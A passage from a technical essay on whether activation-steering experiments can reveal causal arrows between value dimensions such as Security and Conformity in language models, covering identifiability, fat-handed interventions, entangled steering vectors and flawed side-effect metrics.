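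Linearity is harder to guarantee. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so strong steering will push some of them against the ends of the scale. Weak steering is less likely to do this, but it gives noisier estimates. Researchers can test for linearity by doubling the steering, which should double every change, and by steering two values together, which should produce the sum of their separate effects. A graph that passes these tests at one strength and fails at a higher one would still be useful for predicting the effects of weak steering.

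We cannot tell from the measured effects alone whether steering acted directly on only one value at a time. For 17 values, T contains 17 × 17 = 289 numbers, and the causal model also has 289 parameters, one for each of the 272 possible arrows and 17 steering strengths. Some graph will therefore fit almost any table of measured effects perfectly, even if the steering acted directly on several values. Steering the same values with a second method would provide a check, because the arrows should be the same if both methods reach one value at a time.

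### When the values have to be found in the activations

So far the variables have been questionnaire scores. Causal representation learning instead tries to infer the hidden variables that produced data such as texts, images or activations, along with the causal graph that connects those variables. This could reveal whether the model has a single variable for Security or several that the questionnaire combines into one score. It is also much harder, because many different sets of variables can usually describe the same activations.

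*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in linear systems, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify both the variables and the graph. If even one variable has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. According to the survey of related work in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), the full result holds for hard interventions, and later researchers have extended it to activations that depend nonlinearly on the hidden variables. Some of these extensions do not require knowing which variable each intervention targets, only that it targets a single variable.

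A language model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one hard intervention per hidden variable can still be enough to identify the causal structure in that case, as long as the outside influences are not normally distributed. If they are, the correlations between the measured variables do not contain enough information.

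Soft interventions identify less than hard ones, even with a single target. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) show that soft interventions can identify the graph but may leave some variables mixed with their causes. This happens when one of a variable's parents also directly affects all of its children. For example, if Security affects Conformity and Conformity affects nothing, the data cannot distinguish Conformity from a mixture such as Conformity − 0.3 × Security. If the effect of Security on Conformity is 0.6, its effect on this mixture is 0.3, so the data cannot determine how strongly Security affects Conformity. A hard intervention on Conformity would distinguish the two, because it would make Conformity independent of Security, while the mixture would still depend on Security.

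Additive steering is weaker still, because it does not change how values affect one another. If there are no hidden causes, the mixture Conformity − 0.6 × Security is unrelated to Security, and steering Security does not change it. Researchers could therefore describe the same activations using two variables with no arrow between them. Jin and Syrgkanis exclude this case by requiring the strengths of the effects to vary between the conditions that produce the data. The earlier linear method avoids this problem because the questionnaire defines the Conformity score in advance, so researchers cannot replace it with a mixture.

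Jin and Syrgkanis also find that broad interventions can be informative. In linear models with suitable non-normal influences, 17 sufficiently varied conditions would be enough for 17 hidden variables, even if each condition changed the effects on all of them. With single-target soft interventions, the number needed can grow with the square of the number of variables. Role prompts, which change many values at once, might therefore be more useful than SAE features. This would work only if the prompts changed how strongly the values affect one another but not the causal graph or how the activations encode the values, and nobody has shown that they do.

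### Learning directions from differences between texts

Training on differences between activations is one way to get closer to single-target steering. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders, whose features may combine several concepts. The method takes pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts, subtracts one text's activations from the other's, and explains each difference using as few concept changes as possible.

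The method assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, so that a change in a concept always moves the activations in the same direction. It also needs at least as many activation dimensions as changing concepts. If these conditions hold and the changes are varied enough, accurate reconstruction identifies the concepts up to an invertible linear mixture. A learned direction could therefore be Security plus half of Conformity, and steering along it would change both values.

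Requiring sparse changes rules out directions that mix values. If two texts differ only in Security, a correct set of directions needs one change to explain the difference, while a mixed set generally needs several. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with suitably varied pairs, the sparsest solution recovers each concept's direction, though not its scale or its place in the list. Each pair can differ in many concepts, but for any two concepts, each must change without the other in some pairs. In experiments with real text, the method often did better than ordinary sparse autoencoders and some steering methods that use labelled examples.

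This condition is hard to meet when values affect one another. If the pairs were answers from the same model under different personas, and Security always affected Conformity, hardly any pairs would differ in Security but not in Conformity, and the method could not separate the two. Researchers would do better to write the texts themselves, for example by changing how much a passage emphasizes safety while keeping its attitude to social expectations the same.

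Researchers would also have to steer at an earlier layer. Joshi and colleagues used activations after the final layer, where steering can no longer affect any other computation for the current word. At an earlier layer, a change in Security could affect the layers after it, and researchers could measure how the other value scores changed. The method finds directions for concepts but not causal arrows between them, so researchers would still need the linear calculation or something like it to draw a graph.

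Even if steering reaches one value at a time, the steering vector might not be unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adding a component that doesn't affect later layers gives a different vector with the same effects, at least to a linear approximation. Both vectors give the same column of T, so this doesn't affect estimates of the value graph, but it matters if a researcher wants to say that one particular vector *is* the model's Security.

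In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish between controlling a model's behavior and identifying a variable inside the model. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more polite, the researcher can control politeness, but the vector may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. To argue that the vector corresponds to a variable inside the model, the researcher should show that it works on new kinds of prompts, affects only a limited part of the activations, and has effects that combine properly with the model's other computations.

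They also suggest that steering may only require separating a group of related concepts from all the others, not from one another. A developer who wants a more cautious model could be satisfied with a direction that raises Security, Conformity and Tradition together, but a causal graph that includes all three needs a separate direction for each.

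## Why steering may not reach one value at a time

When steering Security also raises Conformity, the change in Security may have caused the rise, or the steering vector may have raised Conformity directly. The formula that recovers arrows from steering results requires the matrix D to be diagonal, which assumes that each steering vector directly affects only its target value. Without that assumption, the measured changes don't determine any of the arrows.

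### The same effects without any arrows

In the earlier two-value example, the matrix of measured effects, T, had the rows (1.111, 0.222) and (0.556, 1.111). Single-target steering would imply an arrow of 0.5 from Security to Conformity and one of 0.2 back. But if neither value affects the other, B contains only zeros, and T = (I − B)⁻¹D becomes T = D. The Security vector then directly raises Security by 1.111 and Conformity by 0.556, and the Conformity vector directly raises Security by 0.222 and Conformity by 1.111. This explanation fits T exactly, and adding more personas would not worsen the fit.

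The same trick works for any other graph. Choose any B for which I − B is invertible, and set

D = (I − B)T

Substituting this into the equation for T reproduces the measured effects exactly. The table shows four of the infinitely many explanations of the same matrix.

| Arrows | Direct effects of the Security vector | Direct effects of the Conformity vector |
|---|---|---|
| Security → Conformity 0.5, Conformity → Security 0.2 | Security +1 | Conformity +1 |
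| None | Security +1.111, Conformity +0.556 | Security +0.222, Conformity +1.111 |
| Security → Conformity 0.5 | Security +1.111 | Security +0.222, Conformity +1 |
| Security → Conformity −0.5 | Security +1.111, Conformity +1.111 | Security +0.222, Conformity +1.222 |

In the last row, Security lowers Conformity, but the vector's direct effect on Conformity is large enough to outweigh this. Steering results alone therefore don't even show whether an arrow is positive or negative.

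A small direct effect can create a large false arrow if the steering is weak. Suppose a vector raises Security by 0.2 and directly raises Conformity by 0.04, and neither value affects the other. The formula divides the change in Conformity by the change in Security, which gives a false arrow of 0.2 from Security to Conformity. Weaker steering wouldn't help, because it would shrink both changes by the same factor.

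The third row shows that a researcher can find one particular arrow without single-target steering. The Conformity vector there acts on both values, but the Security vector has no direct effect on Conformity, so 0.556/1.111 still gives the correct arrow of 0.5 from Security to Conformity. With 17 values, there are 16 possible arrows into Conformity. Each vector with no direct effect on Conformity gives one equation, in which the change in Conformity equals the sum of the other changes, each multiplied by its arrow. Finding all 16 arrows therefore takes 16 such vectors, which can act directly on any number of the other values as long as their effects on those values differ enough. It is hard to make sure that a vector for Security or Tradition has no direct effect on Conformity, because these are the values most likely to overlap with it.

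### Fat-handed interventions

Interventions with this problem are usually called "fat-handed", a term Eronen applied to psychological interventions. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* defines a fat-handed intervention as one that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. A Security vector is fat-handed if it affects Conformity both through Security and by some other route. Changing several scores does not by itself make a vector fat-handed. Kang and colleagues' SAE features each changed about four values, but a feature could do that by acting directly on only one value, if that value affected the other three.

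*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* calls an intervention direct if all of its effects pass through its target, and gives the placebo effect as a case where this fails. If a treatment works only as a placebo, an attempt to control who takes it is not a direct intervention on the treatment, because the attempt itself affects whether people are cured.

Researchers who study obesity have a similar difficulty, since nobody can change a person's weight without doing something else as well. Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, show that if an intervention affects cancer only through obesity, its effect equals the effect of obesity. If it also affects cancer by other routes, the effect of obesity is only part of the total. In simple linear models, that part is the indirect effect, which passes through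 obesity. A steering experiment likewise measures a vector's total effect, which is enough for a developer who wants to know what that vector does but not enough to show that one value affects another.

For some pairs of values, a vector that changes only the intended one may not exist. Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss the relation between a whole and its parts, such as a mimosa leaf that folds because the pressure in its cells drops. Nothing can change the leaf's movement without changing something in the cells, so every intervention on the whole is fat-handed. The same would be true of Benevolence if it consisted of caring and dependability. They also show that a few experiments can't distinguish this case from one where the interventions happen to change both variables. They suggest continuing to look for an intervention that changes the whole alone. If every new one also changes a part,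 the best explanation is that the whole and its parts are not separate. So if a dozen unrelated vectors for Empathy all changed Understanding by a similar route, the most likely explanation would be that the list of values wrongly treats the two as separate.

### Vectors that move more than their target

Steering vectors are often the average difference between texts that express a trait and texts that do not. If the texts that express Security also express Conformity, the vector will contain both. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that this mixing is common, although none used Schwartz's ten values.

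Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made steering vectors for five traits of AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The model, a version of Qwen, worked through 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions. Without steering, it used 78% of its tool calls to ask the user for help. The autonomy vector at medium strength cut these requests from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But at the settings Yap chose for each trait, all five vectors reduced requests for help, by 0.45 to 0.87 standard deviations. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly change one disposition, whether to act independently or defer to the user.

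Part of this result comes from the scoring. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at least once, so the two measures could only move in opposite directions. The vectors also differed in some of their effects. For example, the tool-use vector increased web searches, while the risk vector only suppressed requests. Still, the five separately trained vectors had a large effect in common. Either they share a component, or the model has one disposition that all five traits feed into. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations, and a graph with five nodes would be hard to justify under either.

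Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small open models along two axes that sociologists use to compare countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The models chose between two options in dilemmas about family, work and law, and the researchers kept 300 of these dilemmas for testing. For each steering vector, they divided the movement along the unintended axis by the movement along the intended one. This entanglement ratio averaged 0.72 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. A ratio of zero would mean that steering along one axis caused no movement along the other.

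The two axes also correlate at 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models reflect a real dependency in human societies. They may, but a correlation across countries doesn't show that one axis affects the other, and it isn't on the same scale as the entanglement ratio. Overlap in what the axes measure could explain both the correlation and the entanglement. Attitudes to abortion count towards the traditional axis and attitudes to homosexuality towards the survival axis, so a vector that made a model more liberal about sex and family life would move it along both axes.

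The ratio also depended on the method and the setting. In Llama, it fell from 0.72 to 0.53 when the researchers combined the vector with a prompt about a country. With the vector alone, it ranged from 0.52 in legal dilemmas to 0.81 in workplace dilemmas. These ratios should have been the same if the vectors had only one target and the effect of one axis on the other were constant and linear. The differences are some evidence against a single fixed causal arrow between the axes, though the ratios vary considerably between runs and the prompt has its own effects.

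There is also evidence from inside the models. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for "value heads" by testing how well each attention head's activations predicted whether an answer was, for instance, honest or harmless. Attention heads pass information between positions in a text. The researchers then suppressed the 15% of heads that best predicted each dimension. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the honesty heads reduced the share of honest answers from 61% to 14%, while suppressing the same number of random heads reduced it to 41%. Suppressing the heads for harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty also affected the other two dimensions, which Ma and colleagues attribute to substantial overlap between the sets of heads.

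Steering could directly affect two values if they share heads. But suppressing a head is cruder than adding a vector, as the damage from removing random heads shows. In most heads shared by harmlessness and honesty, the directions for the two values were close to perpendicular, so a vector might change one without the other. Ma and colleagues say that their experiments do not fully establish causality.

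### A target that changes with the question

So far D has been a fixed table of direct effects. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give reasons to think that it changes from one text to the next. They studied 50 concepts in four models and measured how much a small step along a direction raised the probability of words associated with the concept. To a first approximation, the effect is the product of three factors:

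- capacity, or how sensitive the model's output is to that direction at all
- responsiveness, or how much room the current text leaves for the concept to become more likely
- alignment, or how well the resulting change in output matches the concept

In a test on 16,000 texts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a concept's own vector could make the concept less likely. The direction that would best promote a concept also varied by text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, so they were not far from perpendicular. The best direction for one text kept from under 10% to about 40% of its alignment when used on another, depending on the layer.

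These concepts include place names and expressions of trust, and probabilities of single words are very different from a value score. But if value vectors behave similarly, one vector could raise Security on a question about savings, do nothing on a question about travel, and mostly change Conformity on a question about school rules. Its average effects would fill one column of T, and the calculated arrows would describe a mixture of these effects that might not be correct for any of the questions. Averaging over more questions would make the column more precise but would not fix this.

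### Why perpendicular vectors are not enough

Many researchers try to separate traits by making their vectors perpendicular. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that activations along the directions for coordination and power correlate at 0.87, and uses a transformation to make the directions perpendicular before steering. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly removes from each factor's vector the part it shares with the other factors' vectors.

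Making the vectors perpendicular is reasonable, but it doesn't ensure that each one changes only one value. D depends on how later layers respond to a vector, which the angle between two vectors doesn't determine. In a model with only two activations, for example, Security might equal the first, and Conformity might equal 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (1, 0) raises Security by 1 and Conformity by 0.6. Yap's vectors for tool use and risk calibration were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.017, but both reduced requests for help.

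A researcher could instead look for a vector that leaves the Conformity score unchanged. In the two-activation model, (1, −0.75) raises Security by 1 and doesn't change Conformity. But this vector can't be used to test whether Security affects Conformity. If the 0.6 came from a real arrow, the vector lowers Conformity directly by exactly as much as Security raises it, and a researcher who assumed that the vector acted directly only on Security would wrongly conclude that there was no arrow. Choosing vectors for their lack of side effects is sensible in a product, but in an experiment it guarantees that the test will find no effect.

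*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making the vectors for five personality traits strictly perpendicular reduced the dependencies between the traits but made steering much less effective, so it separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The angles also depend on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same pair of attributes can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so choosing a layer only determines how the attributes interfere.

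Two results are more encouraging, though neither establishes that steering can target a single trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for being nervous and being careless correlate at 0.601, yet steering with the nervous vector changed nervousness more than carelessness. The smaller change in carelessness could have been caused by the change in nervousness or directly by the vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) derived directions for five broad personality traits from a model's portrayals of 406 fictional characters and found little overlap between them. But all ten statements in their forced-choice test of steering were about extraversion, so the test couldn't detect a change in any other trait.

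### Different vectors with the same effect

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the non-uniqueness of steering vectors to the null space of the Jacobian. The Jacobian is a matrix that approximates how a model's output changes when its activations change slightly. Adding a component from its null space to a steering vector does not change the output.

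Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on two models and five traits, including formality and agreeableness. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector, then had classifiers score the trait in answers to 100 prompts. Scores with and without the addition differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. They also compared two ways of deriving a vector for the same trait. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The angle between these vectors is about 123 degrees, closer to perpendicular than to opposite, although Venkatesh and Kurapath describe them as pointing in nearly opposite directions.

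The mathematical argument is sound within its linear approximation. The experiments support it less well than they seem to, because Venkatesh and Kurapath treat any difference below 0.2 standard deviations as proof that two vectors are equivalent. With 100 answers for each vector, sampling noise alone would produce an average difference of about 0.11 between two identical vectors, so the results are compatible with either no difference or a modest one. Two vectors that barely affected sentiment would also pass the test. In another experiment, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. They attribute this to the classifiers' scores varying more for these traits, but more variation should make a difference measured in standard deviations smaller.

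The raw output suggests that the added vectors were not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next word. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. The paper also reports that the added vector changed the logits 27–53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Some reduction is expected even if the added vector is not in the null space, because replacement removes one vector and adds another. If the two vectors have unrelated effects of equal size, adding one should change the logits about 29% less than swapping them, and in Qwen the reductions were 27–33%.

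These vectors therefore had similar effects on one trait but different effects on the output as a whole. This matters for a value graph because two vectors that match only on Security could have quite different effects on Conformity, so they can't be treated as interchangeable. Venkatesh and Kurapath scored only the trait they were steering, although they had classifiers for all five.

Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem for claims that one particular vector is the model's own representation of Security, though Shafran and Geva's results limit it somewhat. They calculated sensitivity from the Jacobian, whereas Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from how activations vary. For a typical text, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions out of thousands, so many vectors have little effect. But the sensitive directions change with the text, so a component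 that does nothing on one question may matter on another. The vectors that are equivalent over a whole questionnaire are a subset of those equivalent on any one of its questions.

### Comparing several vectors for one value

Because many vectors can raise the same value, a researcher can compare their effects to check whether any of them also acts on something else. If the effects are linear, vectors that act only on Security should all produce the same ratio of side effect to main effect. In the example, Conformity should rise half as much as Security, whichever vector the researcher uses and however strong it is. If one vector gives a ratio of 0.5 and another gives 0.8, they can't both act only on Security.

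The vectors need to come from sources that are unlikely to share a mistake. One could come from short stories, another from an SAE feature, and a third from the difference between prompted and unprompted answers. Agreement would then rule out direct effects that vary from method to method, but not one that all the methods share. If nearly every text that favours Security also favours obeying rules, all three vectors will contain some Conformity, and the ratios could match perfectly for that reason.

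Two vectors that both raise Security may affect Conformity differently for more than one reason. One of them may also change other values directly. Or Security might be a total, like total cholesterol, with parts that affect Conformity differently, and each vector might raise a different part. In that case each vector changes only Security, but there is still no single effect of Security on Conformity to estimate.

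The test also needs a lot of data. With 101 personas and steering that raises Security by 0.5, an estimated arrow had a standard error of at least 0.11. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.16, so the test could not statistically distinguish a ratio of 0.5 from one of 0.8.

### Changing the strength

A dose-response check repeats the experiment at several steering strengths. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested each vector at five strengths, within a range where the text stayed coherent, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The scores departed only slightly from the line. This is good evidence that a change is a systematic response to the vector and not an accident of one setting.

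When steering a model toward Security also raises Conformity, varying the steering strength does little to show whether the rise in Security causes the rise in Conformity or the vector raises both directly. In either case, doubling the steering doubles both changes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects generally grow as the effect on the target grows, as expected under either explanation.

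A curved response can be more useful than a straight one. If weak steering changes Conformity before it changes Security, Security can't be causing the change in Conformity, provided that the Security score is sensitive enough to register small changes. If Security stops rising while Conformity keeps rising, something else is probably raising Conformity. But Security would also appear to stop rising if its score had reached the top of the scale, so this check works only in the middle of the range. Very strong steering can also change the kind of behaviour. Yap's tool-use vector increased the share of tasks with no tool calls from 38% to 58% at medium strength but produced 4.26 calls per task at a higher strength, so a line through those points would be meaningless.

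### Holding a value fixed

In the chain Security → Conformity → Tradition, steering Security up by 1 should raise Conformity by 0.6 and Tradition by 0.30. A researcher can then add a Conformity vector that lowers Conformity by 0.6, back to its starting point. If Tradition also returns to its starting point, the Security vector affects Tradition only through Conformity, unless another effect happens to cancel a direct one.

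If Tradition stays 0.1 too high, there are three possible reasons. Security may have its own arrow to Tradition, or either the Security vector or the Conformity vector may act on Tradition directly. Holding Conformity fixed doesn't show which reason is correct. The method also requires a good vector for Conformity, and it was already in doubt whether such vectors are available.

To check the arrow from Security to Conformity itself, the researcher would have to hold Security fixed while applying a Security vector. One way is to add one Security vector and subtract another, scaled to change Security by the same amount. If the first raises Conformity by 0.5 per unit of Security and the second by 0.8, a one-unit combination leaves Security unchanged and lowers Conformity by 0.3, so at least one vector has another route to Conformity. In a linear model, this test is equivalent to comparing the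 ratios, so it also misses direct effects that both vectors share.

Comparing steered and unsteered answers that have the same Conformity score, instead of doing the extra steering, can create false effects. If steering raises Conformity, an unsteered answer with the same score probably comes from a more conformist persona. Such personas may also favour Tradition, in which case steering would seem to lower Tradition even if it had no effect on it.

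### Control vectors

Any large disturbance might change a model's answers, so researchers often repeat a steering experiment with random vectors. Ong and colleagues had a second model score each answer from 1 to 4 on many behaviours. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. The typical statistically significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25, around thirty times as large, so general disruption is a poor explanation for those side effects.

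A random vector is a weak control, however, because it has almost nothing in common with any particular concept. Comparing a Security vector with a random one can't show whether the Security vector contains some Conformity. Shafran and Geva also found that vectors made from average differences between texts had 90% more capacity than random vectors of the same length. A learned vector should therefore have larger side effects than a random one, whatever it was meant to represent.

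A better control is a vector made in the same way for an irrelevant concept. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* includes a placebo factor for the day of the week. If a weekday vector changed Conformity as much as a Security vector did, the cause would probably be how the vectors were made. For example, the two sets of texts used to make each vector might differ in tone in the same way. If the weekday vector had less effect, that explanation would be less likely, but the Security texts could still express Conformity in a way that the weekday texts do not.

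### Learning the targets from the data

In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy estimate the intervention targets along with the graph, as Jaber and colleagues do. They add a node for each intervention and allow it to have arrows to several variables. They tested the method on simulated data from a network of five variables, with up to 2,000 ordinary cases and 2,000 cases under an intervention. The algorithm needed more data when it was not given the intervention's target, but it eventually found the correct equivalence class.

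This doesn't contradict the example in which D equals T, because Eaton and Murphy use the correlations in the ordinary data as well as the effects of the interventions. They also assume no loops and no hidden common causes. Under those assumptions and faithfulness, two values that are uncorrelated without steering have no arrow between them, so if one value's vector also affects the other value, the effect must have reached it some other way. Their method also favours graphs with few arrows, and each simulated intervention in fact hit only one variable.

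The persona is a common cause of the value scores, so an analysis that leaves it out can't assume there are no hidden common causes. We can't tell whether a steering vector changed a particular value directly or through another value without that assumption, a similar restriction on the graph, or independent evidence that the vector doesn't act on that value directly.

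## What measured side effects show

When a researcher steers one value and another changes, there are at least three possible explanations. The first value may causally affect the second. The two may be similar in meaning, so that the steering vector changes both directly or the questions measure both. Or the second value may change easily, whatever the researcher steers.

These explanations predict different patterns of side effects. If there is an arrow from Security to Conformity and none back, steering Security changes Conformity, but steering Conformity does not change Security. If the two values are merely similar, steering either one should change the other by about the same amount. If Conformity simply changes easily, steering Hedonism should change it about as often as steering Security does.

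### How a graph can score well without causation

Kang and colleagues judged their graphs by how often the descendants of a steered value changed, compared with its non-descendants. A graph can score well on this measure even if no value affects any other. Suppose that Tradition changes in 20% of cases, Security in 50% and Stimulation in 80%, whichever other value is steered. The graph Tradition → Security → Stimulation would score well because it orders the values from least to most changeable. When Security is steered, for example, its descendant Stimulation would change in 80% of cases and its non-descendant Tradition in 20%.

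| Steered value | Descendants | Rate of change | Non-descendants | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Security, Stimulation | 0.65 | none | – |
| Security | Stimulation | 0.80 | Tradition | 0.20 |
| Stimulation | none | – | Tradition, Security | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.725 | | 0.275 |

The gap is 0.45, larger than any Kang and colleagues found, even though both arrows are false. Reversing the arrows would give a gap of −0.45.

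The PC algorithm could make changeable values more likely to be descendants, even though it has no rule that puts them last. If a value hardly responds to personas or SAE features, most of the variation in its score is noise. It will therefore have few significant correlations and few edges, and a value without edges is never a descendant. Suppose that 12 of the 17 values change 60% of the time and the other five change 30% of the time, whatever the researcher steers, and that the graph joins the 12 in a chain and leaves the five unconnected. Whatever the order of the chain, descendants then change at a rate of 0.60 and non-descendants at an average rate of 0.46. This gap of 0.14 is slightly larger than the published gaps in three of the four settings.

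### Controls that would separate the explanations

Kang and colleagues used reference graphs that were not based on the models' own scores, so beating those graphs doesn't show that the arrows matter. Three other comparisons would be more informative, and all could use the existing data.

One check is to keep the discovered graph but shuffle the names of the values many times, which shows what gap to expect by chance. This would also account for a possible bias in the measure. The published formula doesn't exclude the steered value from its own non-descendants, and since that value has changed in every case counted, including it would add a rate of 1 to the average. With 12 other non-descendants that change half the time, the average would be 0.54 instead of 0.50, and even a random graph would have a gap of −0.04. This could explain part of the GPT-4o graph's negative gaps, and the gaps of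 the discovered graphs would be slightly too small.

Shuffling the names would not expose the problem in the three-value example, because the false graph does better than all five other arrangements. To expose it, an analyst could rank the values by how often they change in the training data. If the graph gives Achievement four descendants, the analyst would predict changes in the four highest-ranked values other than Achievement. If these predictions were as accurate as the graph's, we would have learned from the graph only which values change easily.

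The analyst could also predict changes in the four values that correlate most strongly with Achievement in the training data. Correlations have no direction, so if these predictions were as accurate as the discovered graph's, the graph's arrows would add nothing to the forecasts, even if its edges did.

### The case for similarity

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors reflect Schwartz's circle, using a version with 20 narrower values spaced 18 degrees apart. For each value, they made a steering vector from 200 questions, each with one answer that favours the value and one neutral answer. They then subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each vector and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. If the vectors matched the circle, the similarity would be close to 0.95 for neighbours, zero for values five steps apart and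 −1 for opposites.

The table gives the rank correlation between the actual and theoretical similarities for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

| How the researchers made the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in SAE features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Average difference in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations, without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
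| Best of three methods that optimise the model's output | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Vectors for neighbouring values on the circle tend to point in similar directions, at least if they come from the model's activations. The fit is moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The fit is weaker after instruction tuning, and both of Kang and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too small because it was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, when they come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the values around the circle would give a fairer test.

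Two vectors could be similar because they share arguments, which may explain part of the fit. Most of the examples are based on 9,324 arguments, which yielded 25,517 examples because one argument can count towards several values. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with single-label arguments where they had enough, which made up about half of the new sample. The correlation for the SAE vectors fell from 0.51 to 0.31. They note that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change in the sample may be partly responsible.

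They also measured side effects by steering towards each value in turn and recording how much more often the model chose the answer that favoured each of the other values. This produced a 20 × 20 table with 380 side effects. They then subtracted the average of each row, because some vectors are stronger than others, and the average of each column, because some values are easier to move. Kang and colleagues' measure lacks this correction, which would remove every effect in the three-value example.

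After the correction, the average side effect of the activation-based vectors tended to fall with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between distance and average effect, with the sign reversed, ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the methods that optimise output, it was at most 0.20. These results support the similarity view, but each average combines 20 or 40 side effects, so similarity could still predict the effect for a particular pair poorly.

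Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (*Stories in Space*, 2026) found a similar pattern for emotions and genres. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad or angry a short story was after each sentence, and used the ratings to place the emotions on a map. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of these side effects correlated with closeness on the map at 0.65 for six emotions and 0.42 for six genres.

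The true correlations for side effects may be lower than reported. The p-value given for genres, 0.01, fits 36 pairs better than 30, which suggests that the calculation includes the effect of steering each concept on itself. In those pairs, the distance is zero and the effect is usually large. Still, the result shows that similarity can partly predict side effects without a causal graph.

### Asymmetry as evidence of direction

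Similarity is symmetric because the angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so it can't show which way a causal arrow points. Evidence for the direction has to come from comparing the effect of steering Security on Conformity with the effect of steering Conformity on Security.

Abootorabi and colleagues' table contains 190 such comparisons, but their summary scores don't use them. All three scores compare side effects with distances on the circle, which are the same in both directions, so the scores would have been identical if every side effect had run in the opposite direction.

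Reanalysing the table would be worthwhile, but the individual entries are probably noisy. With 200 examples per value and 10% held out, each entry depends on about 20 questions, so one changed answer moves it by five percentage points. If steering changes a quarter of the answers, the standard error is about 11 points for one entry and 16 for the difference between two. Reducing the standard error of that difference to about 3 points would take around 500 questions per value.

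Correcting for row and column averages works well for testing similarity, but it can also hide a causal direction. One example is the chain Security → Conformity → Tradition, with effects of 0.6 and 0.5, when steering directly changes only one value at a time.

| Steered value | Change in Security | Change in Conformity | Change in Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | – | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Conformity | 0 | – | 0.5 |
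| Tradition | 0 | 0 | – |

On average, steering Security moves the other values by 0.45, and steering the other values moves Tradition by 0.40. Subtracting both averages from the effect of Security on Tradition gives 0.30 − 0.45 − 0.40 = −0.55. The effect of Tradition on Security stays at zero because the two averages subtracted from it are zero. In the corrected table, the effect of Tradition on Security would therefore appear larger than the reverse effect, which is backwards. Values early in a causal chain move many others, and values late in it respond to many others, so subtracting the averages removes some of the evidence for the arrows.

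A safer correction would use control vectors, such as the weekday vector, to estimate how much each value tends to change regardless of the concept being steered. If Tradition changes by 0.1 under vectors for irrelevant concepts, the analyst can subtract 0.1 from its change under every value vector. This preserves the rest of Tradition's response to the Security vector. The analyst should also divide each side effect by the change in the steered value, since vectors may differ in strength.

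An asymmetry that remains after these corrections still doesn't establish that one value affects another unless each steering vector directly changes only one value. Otherwise, the Security vector could produce the same asymmetry by changing Conformity directly. Symmetric side effects don't rule out causation either, because two values that affect each other equally would also produce them.

### Correlated shifts and "coordination hubs"

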